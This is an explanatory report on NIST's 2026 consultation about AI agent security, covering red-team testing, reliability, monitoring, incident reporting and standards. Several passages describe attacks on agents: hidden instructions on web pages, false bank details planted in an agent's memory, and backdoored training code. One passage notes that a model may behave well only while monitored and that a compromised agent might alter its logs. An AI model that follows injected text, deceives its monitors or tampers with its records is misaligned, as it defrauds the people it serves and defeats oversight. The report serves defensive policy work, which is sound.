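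The Frontier Model Forum asked for repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection, and for adversarial tests in "highly realistic production environments". It also asked for general guidance on building and running tests of agents. Google asked for benchmarks designed specifically for agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

It is hard to make a test both repeatable and adaptive. If one red team hijacks agent X in 30% of attempts and another hijacks agent Y in 50%, agent Y may be weaker or the second team may be better. Testers can reduce this problem by using the same automated attacker on both agents, with the same number of attempts and the same information about the defenses. But developers may train their models against that attacker, so testers have to replace it from time to time. Scores from before and after a replacement are not comparable.

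Testers can't safely attack a system that is handling real customers' money, so they need a copy with invented data, and a more realistic copy costs more. They also have good reason to cut the copy off from the internet, because test agents broke into real organizations in the summer of 2026. Disconnecting it makes the test less realistic.

### The case for 99.999%

A test for attacks may miss an agent that fails by itself. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), signed by five researchers, describes how to find such failures. The comment draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers recommended four kinds of test:

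- **Repetition:** Run each task several times (they used five). An airline's agent that grants a refund in three of five identical cases is enforcing the refund policy at random.
- **Variation:** Reword the request, change the data format and simulate technical faults. Agents often coped well with a service that stopped responding but failed when somebody phrased the same request differently.
- **Confidence:** Ask the agent how sure it is and compare its answers with the results. On open-ended tasks, models released over 18 months had not become better at telling which tasks they would get right.
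- **Forbidden actions:** List what the agent must never do, then count the violations and rate how much harm each would cause.

These tests reveal differences that an average score doesn't show. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of invoices correctly. If one always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send those to a clerk, but the clerk has to check every invoice if the other agent fails on different ones each time.

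The researchers thought agents that work unsupervised in critical infrastructure would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. If reliability means the share of tasks done correctly, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%. An agent can be less reliable if a person reviews its work.

They wrote in March that no current agent came close to this standard. Their tests covered models from early 2024 to late 2025, so the results don't show how close the best models are now. They did find that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, because they had more ways to approach a task. A company therefore has to repeat its tests on a newer model rather than assume it is more reliable.

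High reliability matters most in long tasks. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To finish the task 99.9% of the time, the agent must get each step right 99.999% of the time.

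In practice, an agent's steps are rarely independent, so its chance of finishing a task can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent misunderstands the request in one run out of 100 and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 99% of runs succeed too, because all the errors fall in the same run. Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

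Long sessions can have the opposite effect. The Princeton researchers listed the buildup of errors over a session as an important subject for research, since most tests measure single tasks. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at each of its first 50 steps but only a 99% chance at each of the next 50, perhaps because it has saved a wrong fact, its chance of completing all 100 is about 58%, rather than the 90% one would predict from a short test.

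Errors can also be correlated across agents. If three agents check each payment and each independently misses 1% of bad ones, all three will miss about one bad payment in a million. If they use the same model and misread the same ambiguous sentence, all three may miss almost one in a hundred.

Demonstrating reliability this high takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For less than once in 100,000 tasks, the tester needs about 300,000. Five runs per task can reveal that an agent is erratic, but they aren't enough to certify one for use on a power grid. Even 300,000 runs without a failure would provide little evidence about how an agent responds to deliberate attacks.

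The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to borrow from fields that already deal with rare failures. An industrial standard, IEC 61508, sets stricter limits on the probability of failure where the consequences are worse. NIST could similarly match reliability requirements to uses such as healthcare and finance. The Frontier Model Forum also asked for work on reliability in high-stakes uses, and its comment links to the Princeton group's paper.

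### What developers disclose

A company can test its own deployment, but it usually can't inspect the model's training or run a large red team. It needs the developer to explain which attacks it tried, which tools and defenses were on during the tests, what the agent can do by default, and what changes with each update. Without these details, the company can't tell whether a 1% hijacking rate came from a weak attacker or a strong defense.

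Developers publish little of this information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was publicly known at the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 products for automating office work. The researchers attached the paper to their comment to CAISI.

The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Among the 240 entries on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. Only four agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four provided substantive comments.

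These numbers measure how much developers published about safety, not how safe their agents are. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues also left out information about the underlying model, so a long safety report on a model would not count for an agent built on it. That is reasonable, since an agent's safety depends so much on its tools and permissions. Nearly all of the agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so many of the companies selling them probably relied on another developer for information about the model.

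The usual objection to more disclosure is that attackers can use it too. CAISI had raised this concern in its question on the subject, and there is some evidence for it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers beat the defense MELON more often when they knew its design. But they usually succeeded even when they didn't, so secrecy didn't protect it very well.

The danger depends on what the developer discloses. An attacker can use the exact text that slips past a filter, or the details of a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. Knowing that a red team succeeded in 5% of 2,000 attempts with email access turned on would be of little use to an attacker but very informative for a customer. Developers could publish results of this kind and share the more sensitive details with customers under confidentiality agreements. These agreements would not help people who aren't customers but whose data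 an agent handles.

### Why ordinary alarms miss a hijacked agent

Tests can't cover everything an agent will encounter, so companies also need to monitor it in use. Security teams already check their networks for repeated wrong passwords, unfamiliar devices and attempts to open forbidden files. A hijacked invoice agent may show none of these signs, because it can log in with valid credentials from its usual server, read supplier files it is allowed to read, and send an email, as it does every day.

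To notice the attack, the company has to compare what the agent does with what it was asked to do. Reading 300 contracts is suspicious if the request was to record one invoice, but normal if it was to prepare for an audit. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed research on measuring how far an agent drifts from its original purpose during a job. It also suggested "risk budgets", which limit the total exposure an agent can build up over a long task. The Princeton researchers thought changes in how often an agent calls its tools might predict failures.

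All these methods, like filters, will produce false alarms. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all thought standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped. Splunk sells monitoring software, but the other two are nonprofit research organizations.

A useful log connects each action to its cause. For every tool call, it should contain the tool's name and version, the values the model supplied, the tool's response, the credentials the scaffold used, and the text the model had received before it chose the action. An investigator needs that text to find, for example, the sentence in a supplier's email that led to a payment.

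Some logs are too detailed to interpret. A browser agent's log may record a click at a certain point on the screen, but the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "Approve". Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, call this a semantic gap and suggest translating low-level events into meaningful ones. Their paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry.

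Complete logs also take up a lot of space. In a simple scaffold, each call to the model includes everything that came before. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, a company that saves the full input every time stores about five million tokens. Saving only the additions takes 100,000 tokens. But many scaffolds shorten or summarize old text to make room, and the company must save those changes too to be able to reconstruct the model's input at each call.

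### The privacy cost

An agent that handles a company's mail reads about illnesses, salaries and disputes. If the company logs everything the agent reads, it creates a second copy of this material, often in a system that more people can open. Someone who steals the log may get more than they would by breaking into a single mailbox. The company can record an identifier for each access token rather than the token itself, so that the log contains no working tokens.

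Removing names from an agent's log may not keep its user anonymous. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. If an agent booked a flight to Oslo at 9:14 and a hotel near a particular clinic at 9:20, a colleague of the user may easily guess whose agent it was.

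Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs it covers for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly, such as one that plants false notes in an agent's memory. A company could keep a short record of tool calls for a year and the full text for a month, but once the full text is gone, it might know about a bad payment without being able to explain it.

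### NIST's study of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote their study at CAISI, and NIST published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It is separate from the request on agents. CAISI had reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The study covers AI systems in general, but many of the difficulties it describes are worse for agents.

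Scattered evidence is one difficulty. An agent's model may run at one company, its scaffold at a second and its tools at several others, each with its own log. If one company's clock is 40 seconds fast, a payment can appear to come before the email that caused it. Some evidence may not exist, because employees also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

People also can't keep up with everything they are supposed to monitor. Human review is slow and expensive, so companies use other models to do the checking. Workshop participants said that long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor, and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. They were also unsure what a company should do once it notices something odd.

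Deception is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically under security. A model that detects monitoring may behave well while it is being monitored and differently afterward, so companies should not rely on an agent's own account of its work. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent might alter its logs, so software outside the agent's control has to write and store them.

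Organizations also share information poorly. Developers often don't learn how customers use their models, and customers don't learn what happened to other customers. Participants saw little incentive to report incidents, and some didn't know where to send a report. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each problem is. The workshop quotations are anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint about cost came from a small hospital or a large AI developer. The study is most useful as a list of problems to investigate.

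### What an incident report should contain

Most existing forms for reporting AI incidents suit a system that gives one answer to one input. An attack on an agent can run through many steps, tools and other agents, so Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a longer list of what to report. The table applies the main parts of that list to the invoice agent that saved a false account number from a supplier's brochure.

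| Part of the report | What it covers | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | What the agent was allowed to do alone, and what it did alone | Payments needed a clerk's approval, but the clerk had turned this off |
| Inputs and memory | Messages, model reasoning, the source of outside data, and everything read or saved | The brochure and the note with the false account number |
| Tools | Which tools were available, and which the agent used and how | A payment to the false account |
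| Identity and delegation | Whose credentials the agent used, and who passed the task to whom | The agent's own credentials, at the clerk's request |
| Other agents | The planned and actual arrangement, with all messages between them | A second agent had summarized the brochure |

The list's most useful feature is that it repeatedly separates what the designers planned from what happened. A report that described only the design would state that a clerk approves each payment, even if no clerk did. The authors wrote the list for attacks on agents, but suggest that much of it could also describe incidents an agent caused by itself.

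They did not settle which items should be mandatory. A large bank could fill in the whole form, but a small accounting firm may not have the data, and a form that takes a week to complete will discourage reporting.

The Foundation for American Innovation wanted a standard report to include near-misses, such as blocked attempts and injections that a company contained. Reports of these could warn other companies about a new attack before it succeeds anywhere. But a reporting system would need a threshold to keep out most of the false alarms from filters.

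Reports can also help attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to make it reveal secrets in the report that follows. Attackers who know what companies record may also design attacks that leave no trace in those records. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that companies separate the evidence they keep from what they disclose, and give investigators more detail than they give the public.

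For public reports, they prefer fixed categories to written accounts, which can easily give away confidential details. Each category needs to be broad enough to cover several incidents. Listing a "payment agent at a stock exchange" in a small country would identify the victim, but other exchanges would learn almost nothing from "agent in finance".

The Princeton researchers and Pustozerova and colleagues both point to aviation, where reporting systems protect the identity of people who report mistakes. European aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports with protection from punishment, which shows that people can be required to report mistakes without being scared into hiding them. Agent reports will be harder to make anonymous because the evidence may include the developer's private instructions and months of a customer's mail.

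## What NIST was asked to do and what it has done

Commenters' many requests included a standard form for reporting incidents, benchmarks, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, standards for agent identity and help with sharing warnings. They agreed most that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one for agents. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, almost everyone wanted this, from Amazon and Microsoft to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

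### Why extend the old frameworks

Banking groups, the software association BSA and TechNet asked NIST to map new advice to its existing publications, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A bank that follows SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, already has staff, auditors and software to apply and check those controls. If NIST published a separate framework for agents, the bank would have to apply both to an agent that reads its mail, and the two might set different rules for how long to keep logs. The groups also wanted reference implementations, working examples that a company can copy.

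The bank's problem is real, and extending SP 800-53 would also suit established sellers. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services that have passed long and expensive federal security reviews based on that catalog. Building on it preserves the value of that work, while a new framework would bring a start-up closer to an equal footing with these companies.

Siskind and colleagues at FDD also wanted NIST to start from its existing documents, but they described serious gaps in them:

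- NIST wrote SP 800-160, its guide to engineering secure systems, for software that does exactly what its programmers told it to do. The guide has no method for limiting what an agent does with an outside tool, or for verifying safe behavior when outputs vary.
- SP 800-218A, on developing generative AI securely, stops at the model and does not cover how a company deploys or operates an agent.
- SP 800-53 relies on logs that tie each action to a particular actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents.

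NIST would have to write a great deal of new text to fill all these gaps, so the choice between extending and replacing is partly a choice about where to put it. But an extension would also keep the old definitions, including the definition of "incident", which Anthropic and Microsoft both wanted NIST to update.

### Why trade groups wanted guidance to stay voluntary

Nine trade and advocacy groups on Wallsten and Oh Lam's list, including CCIA (2026), urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary and risk-based rather than prescriptive. A prescriptive rule might require a person to approve every payment an agent makes. Risk-based guidance would recommend matching the approval to the possible harm, so an agent could pay a $3 parking fee alone but would need approval for a $30,000 invoice. The risk-based approach wastes less effort, but each company judges its own risk, and a company in a hurry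 will tend to underestimate it.

Technology also changes faster than rules do. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition asked NIST for guidance that it publishes early, revises often and does not tie to particular technologies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Research on defenses supports their request. A rule from early 2025 could have required companies to install one of the attack filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated later that year, and an agency usually needs many months to amend a rule.

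The groups also made an economic argument. The Consumer Technology Association estimated that $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue will be at stake by 2030. Even if that forecast is right, it doesn't show that voluntary guidance is better, because a few large thefts could also keep customers away. CNAS warned that without mature frameworks, companies will either hold back too much or press ahead until a serious breach. That is a good reason to want guidance soon, but it supports binding rules equally well.

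NIST can't regulate AI companies, so the trade groups' plea seems meant more for the agencies and legislators who might later copy NIST's text.

### Requests that went further

FDD wanted that kind of copying. Siskind and colleagues asked NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for agents and the government to buy only from companies that meet them. The requirements would cover what an agent has authority to do, how it calls tools, and how its operator controls changes to it and contains it when something goes wrong.

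They also wanted federal buyers to require "least agency", a principle from the security nonprofit OWASP under which an agent gets only the autonomy its task needs. This differs from least privilege, which limits what an agent can access. A department might limit its travel-booking agent to one airline account and still have to decide whether the agent may buy a ticket without a person's approval.

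FDD recommended deciding which limits matter most by using a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts from unacceptable outcomes. For example, a benefits office might decide that no agent may redirect thousands of pensions at once. Its engineers would then find and remove every route to that outcome, such as a tool that edits bank details in bulk. The method works the same way whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or a badly chosen permission. FDD admitted that the method fails for outcomes nobody has thought of, and wanted monitoring and human oversight alongside it.

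The government can impose conditions as a buyer without a new law, but companies that don't sell to it could ignore them, at least at first. The danger is that a vendor does only the minimum needed to get the certificate. FDD's proposal for tests at first authorization and after each significant update would help, because a vendor cannot pass those tests with paperwork alone.

The Foundation for American Innovation wanted limits on who can use the most powerful agents. It considered a model's trained refusals insufficient and proposed reserving advanced hacking abilities for organizations that have expertise, internal controls and a traceable identity. Some developers already restrict access this way, but their criteria are opaque, and approval from one doesn't count with another. A hospital that wants an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network may have to apply to each developer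 separately. The foundation asked CAISI to design a credential that all developers could accept.

This proposal stretches the scope of the request, which largely excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks. A credential also does nothing about open models, which anyone can download and run. A large company can show "internal controls" more easily than an independent researcher working from home, though such researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix.

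Antitrust law can discourage companies from working together on security. If two rivals discover hidden text that hijacks both their browsing agents, each would gain from the other's findings, but the law restricts agreements between competitors, and cautious lawyers may advise against sharing. In *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, asked NIST to encourage the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to consider a safe harbor for joint work on AI safety and security. The agencies would promise not to challenge certain conduct. They had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and they opened an inquiry into new ones two weeks before NIST's comment period closed.

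The institute also wanted the agencies to update their 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is generally good for competition. The statement describes such information mainly as malicious web addresses, digital fingerprints of harmful files and similar signatures. The institute would add patterns of prompt injection and signs of poisoned training data. This looks like a small and sensible change, since a hidden instruction is arguably a threat signature already. A safe harbor for broader cooperation is riskier, because two companies that agree to delay a new feature for safety also avoid competing on it.

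The institute's other idea, regulatory sandboxes, fits the request less well. In a sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The institute suggested that sandboxes could help with NIST's question about undoing an agent's actions. But relaxing rules doesn't change how a company undoes an action, such as by restoring a deleted file from a backup, and NIST has no rules of its own to relax for AI companies.

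ACT, the app developers' association, asked NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a giant cloud provider. If NIST recommended that companies have someone watch their agents around the clock, each company would need about five employees to cover the 168 hours in a week, allowing for holidays and illness. At $120,000 each, they would cost $600,000 a year, a trivial expense for Google but more than a three-person app developer could pay. NIST could make the recommendation depend on what an agent can access, or let small developers rely on monitoring by the platform that hosts their agents. The second option is cheaper but makes small developers more dependent on the large companies that ACT was worried about.

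### How voluntary guidance can become binding

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a voluntary NIST standard will stay voluntary in practice for long. They argue that lawyers will probably use it as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits, that federal buyers will write it into contracts, and that insurers will add it to their criteria. They give no examples, but there are several.

NIST guidance can become mandatory, and federal procurement is the best evidence of this. In 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, which describes how contractors should protect sensitive government information on their own computers. The Defense Department made the guideline a requirement in its contracts, and in November 2025 it began phasing in a program that makes contractors show that they comply. A machine shop that makes aircraft parts for the department must now follow the guideline or lose the work.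 NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began in 2014 as voluntary advice for companies, and three years later President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

The government can also reverse such a step. In 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to get written assurances that their software suppliers followed secure practices based on NIST guidance, including SP 800-218. The office withdrew this requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide whether to ask for assurances. Wallsten and Oh Lam therefore overstate the case when they write that a standard's effects on competition are "locked in" once it enters procurement and insurance.

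In a negligence suit, the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent pays $80,000 of a client's money to a thief. No statute specifies how carefully a firm must supervise an agent, so the client's lawyer would want to show the jury a NIST guideline that the firm ignored. Courts often admit voluntary standards as evidence, but they don't have to treat them as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. A firm may therefore be found negligent even if it follows common practice or NIST's guidelines.

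Some states give companies a legal defense for following NIST's guidance. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense in certain data breach suits if their security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework such as NIST's. A Texas AI law from 2025 offers a defense to some companies that discover a violation themselves and otherwise follow NIST's *Generative AI Profile* or a similar framework. Neither state requires companies to follow such a framework, but those that don't can't use the defense.

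The evidence on insurance is mixed. An insurer that covers losses caused by agents has good reason to ask whether the customer follows NIST guidance. But The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a small organization, points to a wave of policies that exclude AI losses altogether. Insurers that exclude these losses don't need to ask about an agent's sandbox, though they may begin to if they later sell the coverage separately.

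A commentary in the National Law Review predicted that NIST's documents on agents would become de facto standards. A company whose lawyer believes this will follow the guidance before any court has mentioned it, which helps make the prediction true. Law firms also sell compliance advice, so they have little reason to play down the danger.

The argument would look weak if NIST published detailed guidance on agents and, some years later, contracts, insurance forms and court opinions rarely mentioned it. Whether they do will depend a lot on how specific the guidance is. A plaintiff's lawyer could make little use of a recommendation to "manage the risks of autonomous payments", but a jury could easily tell whether a firm had followed a recommendation that agents pay only accounts already in the ledger. The trade groups wanted guidance that was not prescriptive but included working examples companies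 could copy. The more useful those examples are, the more likely buyers and courts are to treat them as requirements.

Congress or the White House could make the question less important by imposing requirements directly. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on October 14 that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had urged the administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing. Their letter also called for more rigorous tests of whether models can escape sandboxes.

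### CAISI's summary of the comments

CAISI's report on the docket, NIST AI 800-5, is dated May 18, ten weeks after the deadline. In it, Riggs and colleagues summarize what commenters wrote about threats to agents, ways to assess and reduce them, and help the government could offer. They found wide agreement that agents present new threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

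These findings record opinions, so they cannot establish how many companies have postponed an agent project or what each company feared. Such opinions can gain authority as others repeat them. For example, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that many companies and agencies are delaying adoption because agents are hard to control, and it cites CAISI for the claim that security concerns are hindering adoption. A survey of organizations that had considered agents and decided against them would be better evidence.

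The finding about old principles is easier to check. Least privilege, for example, still makes sense for a general assistant, but the company has to grant access for each task because nobody can list in advance what the agent will need. Agreement may have been so wide because commenters who disagreed about almost everything else could accept this finding.

The government roles that Riggs and colleagues list include offering implementation guidance, facilitating information-sharing and promoting standards. The docket contains more concrete versions of each:

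- **Implementation guidance:** FDD wanted temporary advice for agencies that already use agents and cannot wait for NIST's final controls.
- **Information-sharing:** The Agentic Futures Initiative wanted companies to exchange warnings through the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that many industries already have. FDD wanted the US cybersecurity agency CISA to launch one for AI immediately, as the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had proposed.
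- **Standards:** Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and others wanted recognized ways to identify agents.

Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network also asked for an AI version of the CVE catalog, the public list of software vulnerabilities. An ordinary entry names the affected versions of a program, but that isn't enough to describe a weakness to prompt injection, because the attack may work 4% of the time on one model and 30% on another, and may stop working if somebody changes a sentence in the agent's standing instructions. A useful entry would have to give the technique, the models and settings tested, the success rate and the date.

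*Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) describes a broader request from computing researchers, who used their response to ask NIST to create incentives for building security in from the start and to invest in research.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI had not waited for the comments before starting a larger program. On February 17, twenty days before the deadline, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST argued that without confidence in agents and common ways to connect them, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative has three parts, which NIST calls pillars:

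1. **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use as a basis for its own standards. It also wants the United States to lead in the international bodies that write them.
2. **Open protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that keep agents and tools from working together. The National Science Foundation pays for the development and security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
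3. **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to other agents, and develops security tests.

Under the first two pillars, companies write the standards and NIST supports them, as Anthropic and the trade groups wanted. This limits NIST's influence if companies can't agree, or if they agree on a protocol that suits them better than it suits their customers.

According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the third pillar's security tests should help with "consumer comparison" as well as with protocols. Consumer comparison is an unusual aim for a standards agency. A public comparison could push developers to compete on security. An agent's security depends on how it is deployed, but NIST could test products with their default settings, which most consumers would use.

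NIST also planned listening sessions on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI, with a focus on agents. Participants had to register their interest by March 20, and the sessions were to begin in April. The law firm Pillsbury described them as virtual and named finance as one of the sectors. In a session, a bank may share things it would never put in a public docket, such as how an agent project failed. But the sessions leave less of a public record, so a remark made in one is much harder to trace to a later NIST document than a written comment like Okta's.

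NIST promised research, guidelines and other products from the initiative "in the months ahead" without listing them. Its posts on agent identity in August and October fit the research pillar, though that work began before the launch.

### The control overlays

A control overlay, which selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53 for one kind of system, would most directly answer the most common request in the docket. SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and an organization that wants to run one agent needs to know which of them matter and how to apply them.

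The table shows how this could work for agents. The controls are in the catalog, but the last column is an illustration, not NIST's text.

| Control in SP 800-53 | What it asks for | What an agent overlay could add |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow | Control where information may go | Block sending mail after the agent has read both private data and a stranger's text |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give only the access a task needs | Grant access for each task and withdraw it afterward |
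| AU-3, audit records | Log what happened, when, where and who was involved | Save the text the model received before it acted |
| CM-3, change control | Review changes to a system before making them | Test again when a remote tool or the model changes |
| IA-9, service identification | Identify services before communicating with them | Check which agent sent a request and for which user |

NIST had planned overlays for agents before CAISI's request. In August 2025, it proposed overlays covering single-agent and multi-agent systems, generative AI, predictive AI and controls for AI developers. According to Digital Health Insights, NIST expected to publish a first draft overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began on October 1, 2025.

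Progress on the overlays has been slow. On January 8, 2026, the day CAISI's request appeared, NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify but don't choose actions. It accepted early feedback on the outline until February 13. In March, FDD asked NIST to put the two agent overlays first because federal agencies were already deploying agents.

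NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, three weeks after fiscal 2026 ended. The update announced a new name for the project, to comply with the president's order on "Super Intelligence". The updated page still listed both agent overlays as proposed uses. It has no draft of either, and the only overlay text it offers is the January outline.

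NIST has not given a reason for the delay. Predictive AI is easier to start with, because a system that only scores loan applications can't take actions such as sending email. Agents also changed a lot during 2026, so a detailed overlay from January might already need revision. But federal agencies have to secure the agents they run now, and with only the general catalog, each agency has to work out the last column of the table on its own.

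Two of the commenters' objections will apply to the agent overlays when NIST releases them. NIST designed the overlays to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they might not cover an agent that oversteps its task without clearly harming data, as Anthropic feared. A multi-agent overlay that only repeated the single-agent controls for each agent would miss the harmful interactions that the Future of Life Institute warned about. It would also need controls on the messages between agents and tests of the whole group.

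### The draft taxonomy of attacks

NIST moved faster on vocabulary, publishing the draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) on November 9. Its five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. The draft is a new edition of AI 100-2, the guide to attacks that NIST cited in its request.

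The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also covers ways to reduce the damage and has a glossary. The table applies some of these headings to three attacks on agents, but its classifications are illustrative and do not come from the draft.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs to know |
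|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a hotel page | Use | Steal calendar entries | One web page | That browsing agents visit the page |
| False bank details saved in memory | Use, with harm weeks later | Redirect a payment | One supplier's brochure | That the agent keeps notes |
| Flawed code samples that plant a backdoor | Training | Break into customers' websites | Part of the training data | That developers collect public code |

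Classifying attacks by stage helps a company see which ones it can defend against on its own and which, like the third, it has to ask the model's developer about. Common names would also make it easier to compare evidence from people who, like the commenters, divide the same threats differently.

NIST (2026) announced in a bulletin that the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them. An incident report could cite the entry for a specific kind of attack instead of explaining the technique again, and investigators could count how often each kind occurs. The index will need regular additions because attackers combine techniques, as CAISI did when it attacked ChatGPT Agent.

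A taxonomy of attacks does not naturally cover an agent that causes harm on its own. NIST took up this problem in the October incident practices. The draft is open for comment until December 18, so its categories may still change.

### What NIST took from the comments

NIST said in January that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines and contribute to CAISI's own research and tests of agents. Any influence on the tests would be hard for outsiders to see, because a red team doesn't normally publish the source of each idea. Outsiders can compare what NIST names as the basis for its public documents.

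| Output | Basis that NIST names | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of comments, AI 800-5 | The comments | Published in May |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | The request as one of several sources of advice | Running since February |
| Agent overlays | A 2025 concept paper and feedback on it | No draft listed on October 20 |
| Posts on agent identity | Responses to a separate concept paper | Demonstration planned |
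| Incident practices | Existing NIST guides, including SP 800-61 | Version 1.0 in October |
| Attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102 | Literature, talks with experts and NIST's research | Draft open until December 18 |

Only the summary clearly came from the comments. The initiative was under way before most of the large organizations filed their comments, and the overlays and earlier editions of the taxonomy predate the request. NIST would probably have published a new taxonomy anyway, since it had updated the previous one in 2025.

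The comments may still have shaped documents that don't mention them, because some of the people who summarized the comments also worked on those documents. Maia Hamin is an author of both the summary and the taxonomy, and some of the "conversations with experts" behind the taxonomy could easily have covered the same topics as the docket. Peter Cihon, another author of the summary, helped propose the term "AI-induced incidents" at NIST's May workshop, and Anthropic had asked for a term of that kind.

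NIST, however, attributes that workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its plan to update SP 800-61 comes from the workshop's findings, so Anthropic and Microsoft may get the change they asked for without having caused it. Their comments would have mattered most if NIST's new text used a distinction or example that appeared in the docket but nowhere in NIST's earlier work. The draft overlays for agents will be the first good opportunity to check this, as they cover the same subject in much more detail than anything NIST has published so far.
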